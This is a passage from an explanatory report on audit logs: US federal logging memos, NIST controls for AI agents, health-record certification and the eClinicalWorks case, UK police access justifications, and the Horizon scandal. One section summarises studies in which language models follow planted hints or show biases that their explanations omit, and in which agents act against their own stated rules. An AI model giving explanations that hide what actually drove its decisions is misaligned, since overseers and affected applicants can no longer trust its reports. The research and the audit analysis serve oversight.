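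But without the tiers, no one could have seen the shortfall. A comparison with another rating of the same agencies supports this. Each agency's inspector general, its internal watchdog, rates the agency's information security on a five-level scale, and level 4 counts as effective. GAO reports that 15 of the 23 agencies were at level 4 or 5 for incident response in fiscal year 2022. A year later, nine of those 15 were at tier 0, the lowest, for logging. The nine included the Department of Justice, which had been at level 5 for incident response.

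The two scales measure different things, so both ratings could be right. But someone who read only the broader rating would have no reason to suspect a problem with the logs. If the memo had told agencies only to log events "relevant" to investigating attacks, most of the 17 could probably have argued that they complied.

The tiers were still a poor measure of how much work each agency had left. An agency reached a tier only if it and all its components met every requirement for that tier, which officials complained was "all or nothing". One agency had completed 98% of the requirements for tier 1 but remained at tier 0.

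Agencies fell short largely because the order demanded so much, and their failure became public because the order set specific tiers. The missed deadlines are a reason to require fewer logs at first and to report the share of systems that comply, not to make logging rules vaguer.

### The shortfall after 2023

GAO recommended that each of 19 agencies implement the logging requirements in full. It made no recommendation to the US Agency for International Development, whose inspector general had already recommended the same thing. Smaller agencies had trouble too. CPSC OIG's *Define and implement event logging requirements* is a recommendation to the Consumer Product Safety Commission, and the word "define" suggests that the commission hadn't yet worked out what the memo required of it.

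The Environmental Protection Agency told GAO it expected to finish by August 15, 2024, the Department of Labor by September 30, 2024, and the Department of Energy by 2028 where technically feasible. In May 2026 GAO still listed all 19 recommendations as open, because no agency had provided enough evidence to close its own recommendation. Some agencies may have made most of the changes but not yet shown GAO that they had.

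OMB's director had already rescinded the order on May 22, 2026, in *Ensuring Effective and Efficient Agency Logging and Network Visibility* (Vought, 2026). The new memorandum, M-26-14, credits the old one with improving agencies' basic capabilities but describes some of its requirements as neither feasible nor cost-effective for most agencies, particularly keeping "vast quantities of logging data without clear utility".

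*OMB Shifts Federal Cyber Logging Rules to Risk-Based Security*, from GovCIO Media & Research, quotes a former acting chief information security officer at the Department of Homeland Security, now at a private company, who called the change a "practical reset." An analyst quoted by CyberScoop questioned the harm from rescinding the old memo before everything in the new one was in place. The new deadlines run from the publication of a guide by the Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA). *CISA's Logging Reference Architecture Is Here and the Clock Just Started* (Barmettler, 2026) dates that publication to August 20, 2026. Agencies' logging plans were therefore due on November 18, and the first level of maturity is due on December 18, which leaves a gap of almost seven months after the old tiers lapsed.

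### From lists to percentages

The new memo replaces the long list of logs and fields with activities that the logs must support, such as determining which identity performed an operation or which data an attacker affected. Each agency chooses its logs in a plan that it submits to OMB and CISA. This is similar to requiring an AI provider to deposit its list of events and has the same weakness, because an agency can make compliance easier by writing a short plan, unless OMB or CISA objects.

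Agencies now report the percentage of their systems at each level, so an agency that is 98% finished can show that progress. The weakest of five elements still determines each system's level. The table lists three of the new memo's requirements, and its fifth column shows what two of them imply together.

| Level | Deadline | Assets in the inventory | Inventoried assets with the required logs | Lowest share of all assets with logs | Retention |
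|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | December 18, 2026 | 70% | 50% | 35% | 6 months |
| 2 | February 16, 2027 | 80% | 80% | 64% | 12 months |
| 3 | July 6, 2027 | 90% | 90% | 81% | 12 months, 3 of them searchable |
| 4 | None | 95% | 95% | 90% | 12 months, 6 of them searchable |

The second percentage applies only to assets in the inventory, so the two percentages multiply. A system can reach level 3, the highest that agencies must attain, with the required logs from only 81% of its devices and software. As with HR's list of leavers, an auditor would need a source other than the inventory, such as purchase records or a network scan, to check the first percentage.

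The memo also contradicts itself on retention. Its minimum baseline requires six months of immediately searchable logs, but level 3 requires only three months. An agency could reach the required level on time and still breach the baseline, so auditors could reasonably disagree about whether it had complied.

The change in rating scale will make progress hard to judge. GAO plans to assess its open recommendations against the new memo. An agency that was at tier 0 in May 2026 could reach level 3 in 2027 because its logging improved, because the requirements shrank, or for both reasons.

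Both memos mainly measure whether logs exist and how long agencies keep them, a weakness that CISA's guide may help with. *CISA's logging guidance works beyond government* (Zorz, 2026) describes two checklists in the guide. One covers the design of a logging plan, and the other covers whether the plan works in practice, including whether the data arrives in time, has enough detail, and is protected, and whether staff would notice if logging had degraded. Auditors make a similar distinction between design and operating effectiveness, although agencies apply the checklists to themselves.

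The guide also treats the output of AI tools that analyse logs as derived data, not as authoritative records of events. Agencies should keep that output linked to the logs it came from. By the same reasoning, if the recruitment company had a model write daily summaries of its agent's log, it would still need to keep the log entries.

### A control with its own test

Neither memo gives assessors step-by-step instructions for checking a requirement, but the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) does so in a pair of documents that federal agencies already use. SP 800-53 is a catalogue of security and privacy controls, including a family for logs called "audit and accountability". SP 800-53A gives an assessment procedure for each control. Each procedure breaks the control into statements that an assessor must find either "satisfied" or "other than satisfied", and lists what to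 examine, whom to interview and what to test.

Control AU-9 requires an organisation to protect its logs and logging tools from unauthorised access, modification and deletion, and to alert people it has named when it detects any of these. SP 800-53A turns this into three statements, which the table applies to the recruitment agent.

| Statement to determine | Examine | Interview | Test |
|---|---|---|---|
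| The company has named who receives alerts | The logging procedure | The people named | Nothing further |
| Logs and logging tools are safe from unauthorised access, modification and deletion | Permissions on the log folder; the design of the harness | The log's administrator; the harness's developers | Try to edit and delete a dummy entry, using a developer's account and then svc-recruiting |
| The named people receive an alert when the company detects such an act | Past alerts and the responses to them | The people named | Check whether the attempts on the dummy entry raised an alert, and who received it |

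The tests in the last column are only one option. SP 800-53A lists the mechanisms that protect audit information as something to test but leaves the method to the assessor, so a hurried assessor might just look at the permissions screen. The procedure also doesn't set a sample size, although the organisation can choose among three levels of depth and coverage.

NIST selects stronger versions of AU-9 for systems whose failure could do more harm. For moderate-impact systems, only a subset of privileged users may manage the logging. High-impact systems must also store logs on a physically separate system and protect them cryptographically. An agent on a low-impact system could therefore satisfy AU-9 without using a hash chain or storing its log on a different machine.

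NIST's SP 800-53 gives assessors a procedure, and the 2021 memo had nothing comparable. But SP 800-53 lets each organisation choose the events and retention periods, which the memo fixed, so two agencies can both pass while logging very different things. AU-9 covers only records that exist, and a separate control, AU-12, requires systems to generate records of the chosen events. For moderate-impact and high-impact systems, an addition to AU-6 has organisations correlate records from different stores so that they are aware of what is happening across the organisation. It doesn't specifically require anyone to look for entries that one store lacks.

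### Overlays for AI agents

NIST has proposed extending this method to AI through overlays, which are sets of SP 800-53 controls adapted to a particular technology or use. Its August 2025 concept paper proposed overlays for five uses of AI, including single-agent and multi-agent systems. NIST invited comments on the paper, which describes the uses but doesn't contain finished controls for agents.

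An overlay that adapts AU-9 has a practical advantage over new rules because it can keep the existing assessment procedure. Assessors would need to learn only what is different about agents. The overlay could bar the agent's own account from changing the log, and require the assessor to test this through every tool that can write files or run commands. It could also require alerts to go to someone outside the team that runs the agent. Adapting AU-9 would not ensure that the log is complete, so the overlay would also have to require reconciliation with a second record.

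## Certified health-record software in the US: passing the test and failing in use

NIST leaves assessors to devise their own tests of a log, but the US programme for certifying electronic health records published the steps for testing a product's audit log, which automatically records who did what with which patient's data. In 2017 eClinicalWorks, one of the largest vendors of health-record software, agreed to pay $155 million to settle a lawsuit. The government alleged, among other things, that the company had rigged a certification test and that its audit log was inaccurate.

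### What a certified product must log

In 2009 Congress created payments for doctors and hospitals that adopted certified health-record software and made "meaningful use" of it. To get a certificate, a developer had to attest that its product met criteria set by the Department of Health and Human Services (HHS), and the product had to pass tests by an independent body. The Office of the National Coordinator for Health Information Technology (ONC), part of HHS, runs the certification programme. Certification is voluntary for developers, but doctors and hospitals could not claim the payments for using uncertified software.

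HHS's *2015 Edition Health Information Technology (Health IT) Certification Criteria* (2015) contains three criteria for audit logs, which HHS has since updated. The main one is 45 CFR 170.315(d)(2). According to ONC's *Auditable events and tamper-resistance* (2024), it has five requirements:

1. The product can record actions on patient data, changes to users' rights, and any switching on or off of the log itself, with times from a synchronised clock.
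2. Logging is on by default.
3. If users can switch logging off, only a limited set of them can do so.
4. The product can't change, overwrite or delete entries.
5. The product can detect whether someone has altered the log.

Criterion (d)(3) requires the product to create a report for a chosen period and sort its entries. Criterion (d)(10), which ONC's *Auditing actions on health information* (2020) calls an "abridged" version of (d)(2), is for products certified only for the interfaces that other programs use to reach the data.

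These criteria are much easier to test than Article 12 of the EU AI Act, but (d)(2) still has gaps. The fourth requirement applies only to the product, so only the fifth provides a way to catch an administrator who edits the log file with another program. A developer must show that the product can use NIST's time servers, but ONC doesn't require anyone to use them after certification. A log entry must show that a user opened a patient's medication list, but it doesn't have to show which medicines were on it.

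ONC's definition of a user includes a software program that interacts directly with the product. An AI agent that edits patients' charts through certified software should therefore appear in that software's log, which the agent's harness doesn't write. A hospital would get a second record of the agent's edits without building another logging system, if the agent has its own account and the log is complete.

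### What the laboratory did

ONC's *2015 Edition §170.315(d)(2) Auditable Events and Tamper-resistance* (2017) sets out the test for each requirement.

| Requirement | What the developer provides | What the tester verifies |
|---|---|---|
| Recording | A user performs each action the product supports | Each action has a correct entry |
| On by default | Documentation | The documentation describes the right default |
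| Restricted switch | A user shows who can turn logging off | Only an identified set of users can |
| Protection | Documentation of how it works | The product can't change, overwrite or delete entries |
| Detection | Documentation of how it works | The product detects an alteration |

To test recording, the tester watches a user perform an action, such as printing a chart, and then looks for its entry in the log, so a missing entry is obvious. The procedure lists eleven kinds of action, including emergency access to a patient's data. If a developer claims that the product doesn't support one of them, the tester checks that users can't perform it. Otherwise, a developer could avoid part of the test by falsely claiming that an action isn't supported.

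Testing one example of each action is enough if the software handles all similar cases the same way. But a user may be able to print from five different screens, and the programmers may have forgotten to add logging to one of them. The procedure also doesn't specify how to attempt an alteration, so a tester who tries only the product's own menus would learn nothing about edits to the underlying file.

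Even a thorough laboratory test can only establish design effectiveness, because operating effectiveness depends on what happens after a clinic installs the product, changes its settings and receives updates.

### The case against eClinicalWorks

Brendan Delaney, a software technician for New York City, worked on installing eClinicalWorks' software at the Rikers Island jail. In 2015 he sued the company under the False Claims Act, which lets private people sue on the government's behalf and keep a share of any money recovered. According to HIT Consultant, he alleged that the company had failed to meet audit-log requirements, tested its software inadequately before release, and left urgent faults uncorrected "for months and even years".

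The government took over the case and filed its own complaint. The Justice Department's *Electronic Health Records Vendor to Pay $155 Million* summarises the allegations, including that eClinicalWorks rigged the test of standardised drug codes. A product was supposed to retrieve any code from a complete database. The government alleged that eClinicalWorks typed only the 16 codes needed for the test directly into its software, and concealed from the certifying body that the product did not meet the requirements.

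The government also alleged that the software did not accurately record user actions in an audit log, and that it did not reliably record diagnostic imaging orders or check for drug interactions. Doctors had claimed federal payments for using software that, by the government's account, should not have been certified. The government therefore held the company responsible for false claims that its customers had submitted. It separately alleged that the company paid kickbacks, which MedCity News (2017) put at $392,000 or more, to customers who promoted the product.

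The Justice Department states that the claims "are allegations only, and there has been no determination of liability", and its announcement reports no admission by the company. The company and three of its founders agreed to be liable for paying $154.92 million, and a developer and two project managers agreed to pay $80,000 between them. Delaney's share was about $30 million. The company also had to retain an outside organisation for five years to assess its software quality controls and report every six months.

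The company would probably not have accepted such terms if the government had no case. But a defendant may also settle because the False Claims Act allows triple damages, and a settlement doesn't show which allegations would have survived a trial. The allegation about the audit log is among the least detailed. The announcement doesn't specify which actions the log omitted or recorded wrongly, or how often. It also doesn't connect the log with the alleged rigging, so the log may have passed an honest demonstration and then failed in situations that the test didn't cover.

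Whether or not the allegations were true, the case began when a technician who had seen the software in use sued. In *DOJ Announces Novel FCA Settlement with Leading Electronic Health Record Provider eClinicalWorks* (2017), Ropes & Gray read the settlement as a sign that prosecutors would examine health-record software more closely. But prosecutors can act only after the fact, and this case depended on the technician's willingness to sue.

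### Tests that developers know in advance

Publishing a test makes two laboratories more likely to reach the same result, shows developers what to build, and lets a developer who fails see why. The test is also partly meant to get developers to prepare for it. If a developer adds logging for emergency access because the test includes it, the test has improved the product.

Problems arise when passing the test takes much less work than meeting the requirement. Typing in 16 codes is far easier than connecting a product to a complete database and keeping it up to date, and a tester who uses the same 16 codes every time can't tell which the vendor has done.

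Choosing the codes at random would solve this problem cheaply. Suppose the database has 10,000 codes and a product contains only the 16 from the published test. It passes the published test every time. If the tester instead picks a single code at random on the day, the chance of passing is

16 / 10,000 = 0.16%

The requirement, the database and the selection method can stay public. Only the selected codes have to be secret, and only until the test begins. This is also a reason to include some unannounced cases in tests of AI agents.

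Random selection is much less effective at catching small gaps. A product that lacks 1% of the codes would pass a test of 16 random codes about 85% of the time (0.99¹⁶). By the sampling formula used for leavers, the tester would need 299 codes to reduce that chance to 5%. This is practical for drug codes because software can look up 299 of them in moments.

An audit log is harder to test this way because nobody has a database of everything a user might do. A tester could list every screen and interface through which a user can print, change or export data, and test a selection of them without notice. This would probably find the forgotten print screen, but not a log that drops entries only when 200 people are using the system at once. To find those missing entries, someone has to compare the log with another record from a working clinic, such as the print server's list of jobs.

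### Checks on certified products in use

Several checks other than the laboratory test could in principle have caught an inaccurate log, but few of them cover it well.

| Check | What happens | Does it cover the audit log? |
|---|---|---|
| Complaint-driven surveillance | The certification body investigates when it has reason to doubt a product | Yes, but somebody has to notice a fault |
| Random surveillance | The certification body examines randomly chosen products where customers use them | It can, but these checks have been optional since 2020 |
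| Real-world testing | The developer plans tests in real settings and publishes the results each year | No |
| Developer's attestation | The developer declares that the product meets the criterion | Yes, but nobody tests the product |

The 2015 rule required certification bodies to examine a random 2% of certified products each year. ONC stopped enforcing that requirement in September 2017, and a 2020 rule made the examinations optional. Complaints are a poor substitute for finding faults in logs, because a doctor who notices that an imaging order has disappeared has no reason to notice that the log lacks an entry for it.

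The 21st Century Cures Act of 2016 introduced real-world testing, which has produced useful numbers for functions other than audit logging. MEDITECH, a large developer, reported 17 million exchanges of patient documents in 2024 with a success rate of 99.67%, which implies about 56,000 failures. The figure is self-reported, but a customer or regulator can at least ask about the failures. A similar figure for the share of user actions with a correct log entry would be very informative, but developers don't have to produce one because ONC lists the audit-log criterion, (d)(2), as outside the scope of real-world testing.

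The log is no longer tested in a laboratory. On September 21, 2017, less than four months after the eClinicalWorks settlement, ONC moved (d)(2) to self-declaration, and it did the same for (d)(10). The certification body now verifies only that the developer has attested that its product conforms, which an auditor would class as no more than inquiry.

One defense of the change is that demonstrating eleven actions proved little and cost money. Some developers also check their products carefully before they attest, although a developer who had checked nothing could sign the same declaration. OpenEMR's *Auditable events and tamper-resistance (MU3)* records one such check, in which the open-source project went through the required contents of the log and found that the rule cited two sections of a technical standard that no longer existed in the current version. ONC's guide confirms the mistake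 and gives the right sections.

### The attempt to drop the criteria

In December 2025, HHS's *Health Data, Technology, and Interoperability* (2025) proposed removing 34 of the programme's 60 criteria, including every privacy and security criterion, among them all three for audit logs. It also proposed cutting back real-world testing, which ONC had partly stopped enforcing that June.

HHS argued that the burden of the privacy and security criteria outweighed their benefits. Medicare's programmes required doctors to have certified security functions but not to use them. Certification also gave doctors no defence if they broke the federal health-privacy rules, which apply whether or not their software is certified, and many people wrongly assumed that it involved deep security testing. HHS expected developers to keep the functions without being told to, partly because they had demonstrated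 many of them consistently for years. This is weak evidence for the audit log, because since 2017 developers had only had to declare that they conformed.

HHS also argued, more convincingly, that a certified product can't secure all the systems a hospital runs. Developers had responded to the criteria by building security functions into their own products, which made it harder for hospitals to use a separate audit log across all their systems. A separate log would be better protected from the people who run each product. But it can usually store only what each product sends it, so a hospital would still need assurance that the health-record software reports every action.

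Drummond Group's *How the HTI-5 Proposed Rule Affects ONC Certification* called the proposed removal "a notable shift" because the criteria had served as a baseline check of functions such as audit logging. Drummond tests and certifies these products, so it has a commercial interest in the programme. HHS offered an alternative that would keep only the three audit-log criteria, saying they may help identify fraud and abuse and support civil and criminal investigations.

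The final rule, HHS's *Health Data, Technology, and Interoperability* (2026), was much more limited. Vaidya (2026) reports in *ONC cuts health IT certification criteria in HTI-5 final rule* that it removes 14 criteria and revises seven. In the investment newsletter article *HHS Cut 14 Health IT Rules, Not 34*, Gayed (2026) says it keeps every privacy and security requirement, which would include all three audit-log criteria. The concern about fraud may be one reason for this, but it can't be the only one if HHS also kept the criteria that its alternative would have removed.

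GAO's *Department of Health and Human Services* lists December 28, 2026 as the effective date for most of the rule. Keeping the audit-log criteria doesn't restore the laboratory test, so developers will continue to certify their own logs by declaration unless ONC also changes how it checks compliance.

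## Police database logs: why a recorded reason is weak evidence

An accurate audit log can show that someone opened a neighbour's file, but not whether they had a proper reason to. The EU's 2016 Law Enforcement Directive requires police and other criminal-justice authorities to log their reason for accessing personal data too. The UK adopted the same rule in 2018 and dropped it in 2025, partly because an officer who misuses a database is unlikely to record the real reason.

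An agent's log could have a similar field. De Boer, the PwC partner, complained that logs may show that an agent called a tool but not why. Language models readily generate explanations for their actions, so a harness could require one before every tool call and store it. Whether that would help an auditor depends on what a written reason can prove.

### What police forces had to log

Article 25 of the directive requires logs of at least six operations on personal data in automated systems: collection, alteration, consultation, disclosure, combination and erasure. It requires details of only two of them, consultation (looking at data) and disclosure (passing it on). Logs of these two must make it possible to establish the justification, the date and time and, as far as possible, who consulted or disclosed the data and who received it. An entry showing only that someone erased a file would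 therefore arguably comply.

Authorities may use the logs only to verify that processing was lawful, to monitor themselves, to protect the data's integrity and security, and in criminal proceedings. A supervisory authority can ask to see them. The article doesn't require anyone to review the logs routinely, so a force could comply even if nobody read them.

The UK copied these duties almost word for word into section 62 of the *Data Protection Act 2018* (2018). Systems set up before May 6, 2016 were exempt until May 2023 if compliance would take disproportionate effort. The Home Office's *The Data Protection Act 2018 (Transitional Provision) Regulations 2023* (2023) extended the exemption to May 2026. By 2023, many core police systems met most of the requirements, but some older off-the-shelf products could not record a justification at each access, or show who had received data and why.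 Without the extension, officers might have had to write these details on paper. Twelve EU countries also postponed the duty for their older systems until 2026. The Home Office singled out recording the justification as particularly difficult.

An auditor could easily test whether the justification field was filled in. It is much harder to decide whether "police purposes" counts as a justification, and harder still to find out whether it was the real reason.

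### Why the UK dropped the justification

The Data (Use and Access) Act 2025 removed the duty to log a justification. The change took effect in August 2025, according to the law firm Taylor Wessing (2025).

The government gave two main reasons in the Department for Science, Innovation and Technology's impact assessment, *Data (Use and Access) Act* (2024). First, it was difficult to record a justification automatically in police systems, so officers often had to type it. Second, the field did little for accountability, because someone misusing a database would probably enter a false reason. The *Data (Use and Access) Bill factsheet* (2024) adds that investigators "rarely relied upon" typed justifications, but it doesn't say how many investigations they had helped or misled.

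The expected saving was about £42.8 million a year. London's Metropolitan Police reported 22.42 million accesses to four of its systems in 2021 and estimated that each justification would take two minutes. The central estimate uses 80 seconds and multiplies the number of accesses by three to cover all forces:

67.25 million accesses × 80 seconds ≈ 1.5 million hours a year

At £28.65 an hour, this comes to £42.8 million. Different assumptions about time, wages and the number of accesses give savings of £8.6 million to £142.1 million. DSIT describes the calculation for the Metropolitan Police as an indication of scale, not an accurate estimate.

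The calculation also assumes one written justification per login. Some officers used exempt systems that couldn't record one, so part of the saving may come from justifications that nobody was writing. On the other hand, an officer who logs in once and looks up ten people should have written ten justifications.

The campaign group Rights & Security International objected in its *Briefing on the Data (Use and Access) Bill* that the Bill would make the police less accountable. It cited the case of Sarah Everard, a murder victim. Seven Metropolitan Police officers had looked up her personal data, and an investigation concluded that this was gross misconduct. The case shows that officers do misuse their access, but not whether the justification field helps to catch them. An investigator first needs to know who opened the file and when, and the Bill would keep those fields.

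| Detail of a consultation or disclosure | Still required in the UK? | What an investigator could compare it with |
|---|---|---|
| Date and time | Yes | The officer's shifts |
| Who consulted or disclosed the data | Yes, so far as possible | The list of accounts and their holders |
| Who received disclosed data | Yes, so far as possible | The recipient's own records |
| Justification | No | The case file, if the officer named a case |

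The November 2025 update of *What is logging?*, guidance from the UK's data protection regulator, the Information Commissioner's Office (ICO), describes a log as a record of "who, what and when". In one of the ICO's examples, a force suspects an officer of using the Police National Computer to check on a neighbour. The ICO explains that the log should show what information was available to the officer at the time, which an investigator can establish without relying on the officer's account.

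### Reasons that language models leave out

A model's stated reason can be wrong even if the model has no motive to lie. The model produces an explanation the same way it produces any other text, and the explanation can omit something that changed the decision.

To test whether a model reports what influenced its answer, researchers usually ask it a multiple-choice question, then ask it again with a hint, such as a remark that the user thinks the answer is B. If the model switches to B, they check whether its reasoning mentions the hint. Turpin and colleagues showed in 2023 that models could follow such hints without mentioning them. In 2025, Chen and colleagues found that Claude 3.7 Sonnet acknowledged the hints that influenced its answers only 25% of the time, and DeepSeek-R1 did so 39% of the time.

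Young (2026), in *Lie to Me*, extended the test to 12 models with publicly available weights, using 498 questions and six kinds of hint. When a hint changed the answer, the worst model acknowledged the hint 39.7% of the time and the best 89.9%. These figures depend partly on how the answers are classified, since three methods applied to the same answers gave overall rates up to 12.9 percentage points apart.

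A harness that stores only a model's answer would also lose many of the acknowledgements an auditor would want to see. Reasoning models write out their thinking before they answer. In a keyword search, Young found acknowledgements in about 87.5% of the thinking texts but only 28.6% of the answers. Young suggests that the models suppress the acknowledgement, although a short answer would leave out more in any case.

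Planted hints are artificial, but Arcuschin, Chanin and colleagues (2026), in *Biases in the Blind Spot*, tested decisions much like the recruitment agent's. They gave seven models 1,336 pairs of résumés and job descriptions and asked whether to interview each candidate. They then changed one attribute at a time, such as replacing "Neil" with "Neila", and compared the decisions. An attribute counted as an unmentioned bias if it shifted decisions significantly and the models cited it in no more than 30% of the cases where the decision flipped.

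Five of the seven models favoured women in this sense, and five favoured candidates with Black-sounding names. The shifts were about 3 to 5 percentage points. For most candidates the attribute made no difference, so an auditor reading the reasons one at a time would probably notice nothing.

A loan application from the same study shows how a reason can be accurate and still misleading. The researchers changed one sentence about the applicant's religion and left the finances alone. Claude Sonnet 4 rejected one version, citing the applicant's debts relative to income, and approved the other, saying that the applicant's creditworthiness outweighed the same debts. Both explanations cited real figures without mentioning religion.

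The method is limited because language models wrote the altered applications, and some alterations may have changed more than the intended attribute. The hiring test also used a single job description, for a software engineer. Arcuschin and colleagues found many other attributes that shifted decisions and that the models' output did mention, such as how far away a candidate lived.

The seven models are also old now. In a hiring test from November 2026, *Fast, Cheap, and Fair?* (2026) found no statistically significant effect of demographic attributes on the scores or rankings given by GPT-6 Luna and GPT-6.1 Sol. The paper cautions that this doesn't prove the models are unbiased, partly because rerunning the same applications changed the shortlists about as much as changing the demographic attributes did, or more.

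Less biased decisions don't necessarily come with more complete explanations. *Do Frontier Models Seek Safety Evidence Before Acting?* (2026) tested four models, including GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.8. Changing a report's framing reversed between half and four-fifths of a selected set of decisions, but the models' explanations mentioned the framing in only 20% to 68% of cases. Part of the gap may be because a changed number is easier to name than a changed tone.

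### Did the agent do what it said?

An agent may also state a decision and then do something else, or state a rule and then not follow it. *Doing What They Say, Not What They Reason* (Wang, 2026) separated these two faults by having models play poker. In one test, the agent had to write down its estimated chance of winning, the chance it needed to justify staying in, the rule it was applying and its decision. A program then compared these statements with each other and with the agent's move.

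The agents nearly always did what they had said they would. The move contradicted the stated decision in 0.7% of cases for Claude Haiku 4.5 and 1.4% for DeepSeek-Reasoner. When Wang used a program that guessed the decision from phrases in free text, the apparent rate for Haiku rose to 26.4%, mostly because the program picked out moves that the agent had considered and rejected. A company that wants to check stated decisions automatically should have its agents record the decision in a separate field.

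The decision didn't always follow from the stated rule. In one case Haiku estimated a 42% chance of winning, needed 16.7%, and wrote that it should raise if its chance exceeded the required one by more than five points. It then called instead, citing its hand's "marginal strength". In 218 of Haiku's decisions, the inputs were plausible and the rule was correct, but the decision contradicted the rule. All but one of these decisions were more cautious than the rule. Telling the model to apply the rule mechanically reduced such contradictions from 13.9% to 6.8% of decisions.

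### A reason is not a cause

A reason field can prove what reason the agent gave and, if the timestamp is reliable, when it gave it, but not that the reason caused the decision. A reason is a cause only if the decision would have been different without it, and even a complete, signed log records only what happened.

An auditor can look for the cause of a decision by running the agent again. Suppose the recruitment agent rejects an applicant for a warehouse job and gives the reason "no forklift licence". The auditor runs the original application 50 times and an otherwise identical copy with a licence added 50 times. If the agent rejects the original 48 times and the copy 5 times, the licence clearly matters. If it rejects the copy 47 times, adding a licence wasn't enough to change the result.

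Even the second result doesn't prove that the stated reason was false, because the applicant may also have lacked experience, and either gap alone might have led to a rejection. The first result doesn't rule out other causes either. The applicant's age might also matter, and the auditor would have to vary it separately to find out.

The test also needs a control for the edit itself. Rastogi (2026), in *Does a model's stated reason for rejecting a candidate do any work?*, gave small open models quiz questions with several possible answers, each with a short profile. The models picked an answer and named a fact missing from the profile of another answer. Rastogi then inserted a sentence stating that fact, or an irrelevant sentence of about the same length, and asked again. The missing fact changed the choice significantly more often than the irrelevant sentence did in only one of three experiments.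 The irrelevant sentence also had more effect in the profile with the named gap than in one the model hadn't mentioned. An auditor who added only the forklift licence might therefore mistake the effect of editing the application for the effect of the licence.

Unlike a police officer's decision to look up a neighbour, an agent's decision can be rerun, but only if the company has kept the application, the prompt and the settings, and the vendor still offers the same version of the model. These records are more useful than the reason field for finding the cause of a decision.

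### The case for keeping the field

The UK is right that a dishonest officer will enter a false reason, but a false reason can help expose misuse. An investigator can check an entry such as "burglary, case 1182". If the case doesn't exist, or the officer never worked on it, the entry is evidence of misuse. If the log has no field for a reason, the investigator has to ask for one months later, when the officer may know what the other evidence shows. The recorded reason must be specific to be useful in this way, because "police purposes" could describe almost any search.

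The same is true of agents. In a preliminary test, Rastogi found that about 32% of the models' specific rejections cited a missing fact that was in the profile. Newer models may do much better on job applications, but a company could measure the rate by comparing each stated reason with the application. If the agent writes "no forklift licence" about someone whose application lists one, the company has found a fault without needing to know what really caused the rejection.

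Stated reasons also contain some information about how a model decides. *A Positive Case for Faithfulness* (2026) tested whether one model could predict another's behaviour better after reading its explanations. The explanations helped for every model tested, and for the best ones they corrected roughly a third of the wrong predictions. An investigator with 40 disputed rejections could reasonably use the stated reasons to decide which possible causes to test first.

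The cost of recording reasons is also a much weaker objection for agents. An officer needs perhaps 80 seconds to type a reason, while a model can add a sentence to its output at little expense. But the reasons may contain sensitive details about applicants, so the company would have to protect them like the rest of the content.

The greater danger is that people will trust the reason field too much. A recruiter who reads a fluent explanation may approve a rejection without opening the application, and the company may later cite the same explanation in court as proof of why it rejected the applicant. The log should therefore label the explanation as written by the model and store it separately from what the harness recorded, such as which application the model received and which tools it called.

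## The Post Office Horizon system: changes its records did not show

If a log doesn't show who or what wrote each entry, a reader may blame the wrong person. The UK's Post Office used evidence from Horizon, an accounting system with this fault, to prosecute people who ran its branches. Staff at Fujitsu, the technology company that supplied Horizon, could change a branch's accounts remotely, and for years no log recorded what they had changed.

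Courts wrongly convicted around 1,000 sub-postmasters between 1999 and 2015, according to The Independent's *Post Office Horizon scandal may have caused at least 13 suicides*. The public inquiry found that at least 59 people had contemplated suicide and that there was a "real possibility" that 13 people had killed themselves because of what happened to them.

### From the branch counter to the courtroom

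A sub-postmaster runs a Post Office branch under contract, usually as a small business. Staff entered every sale, bill payment and cash withdrawal at a Horizon terminal, and Horizon calculated how much cash and stock the branch should hold. At the end of each accounting period, the sub-postmaster counted the cash and stock. If Horizon calculated £20,000 and the branch held £18,000, the Post Office usually demanded the £2,000 difference from the sub-postmaster.

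Comparing Horizon's cash figure with a branch's own count can't show which is wrong. The money might be missing, someone might have made a mistake at the counter, or Horizon's figure might be wrong. Horizon had no button for disputing the figure, and a branch had to submit a balanced account before it could start the next period. Some sub-postmasters therefore declared cash they didn't have, and later pleaded guilty to false accounting.

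Fujitsu also kept a fuller record, the audit store, which held copies of branch transactions and system events. Sequence numbers and checksums protected these copies against later alteration. When the Post Office asked for a branch's data, Fujitsu extracted part of that data into a spreadsheet.

A court typically saw Horizon's figure for the shortfall and the result of a cash count at the branch. Sometimes it also saw one of these spreadsheets, with a statement from a Fujitsu employee. In many cases the Post Office never asked for the spreadsheet.

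### What the High Court found in 2019

In *Bates & Ors v the Post Office Ltd* (2019), a case brought by 555 sub-postmasters, the High Court found that bugs in Horizon could create shortfalls in branch accounts and had done so many times.

One bug was discovered in 2015 at Dalmellington in Scotland, where a sub-postmaster recorded a delivery of £8,000 in cash. Horizon recorded it four times, so the branch appeared to be missing £24,000. Three of the four entries failed the auditor's test for occurrence. Checksums couldn't reveal the problem, because nobody had altered the entries after Horizon wrote them. Comparing the entries with the list of cash pouches sent to the branch would have revealed it, because there was only one pouch.

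The Post Office had denied for years that anyone could change a branch's accounts remotely. The judge found that Fujitsu staff could insert, change or delete data in those accounts without the sub-postmaster's knowledge. In the version of Horizon that branches used until 2010, some transactions that Fujitsu staff inserted looked as if the branch had made them.

Nobody could tell from the logs of privileged access whether this had happened in a particular case. The logs began only in 2009, and until July 2015 they recorded when a privileged user logged on and off, but not what the user did in between. Such a log might show that an engineer was connected to the branch database from 09:02 to 11:47 on the day a £2,000 shortfall appeared, but not whether the engineer had caused the shortfall or only read some data.

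The spreadsheets could also make an automatic reversal look like the branch's own. In 2013 Helen Rose, a fraud analyst at the Post Office, looked into a disputed £76.09 phone bill payment at a branch in Lepton, Yorkshire. The usual extract appeared to show that the branch had reversed the payment. Fujitsu's fuller data showed that Horizon had reversed it automatically after a lost connection. Rose warned that people could misinterpret such extracts when using them in prosecutions.

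The Lepton extract lacked the field that distinguished an automatic reversal from a manual one, so it would have misled a court even if every value in it had been correct. The proof by Nian and colleagues about fields missing from a log also applies when the log is complete but someone exports only some of its columns.

### The auditors' warning in 2011

In its *Management letter for the year ended 27 March 2011* (2011), the Post Office's auditor, Ernst & Young, had already criticised excessive privileges on Horizon's branch database, including those of a role that support staff could use to change data.

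The letter's covering note explains that the auditors reviewed controls to help them form an opinion on the company's accounts as a whole, and that their main aim was not to find weaknesses or fraud. They established that privileged users could change data, which was enough to contradict the claim that nobody could change a branch's accounts. They did not establish that anyone had changed a particular branch's accounts.

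The Post Office responded to the finding. A summary released by the Post Office Horizon IT Inquiry (2024) lists the review of privileged access as a high priority and mentions a joint board to manage the repairs. Fujitsu was also considering whether to adopt some of the controls in SAS 70, the American standard then used for reports on a supplier's controls and a forerunner of SOC 1 reports.

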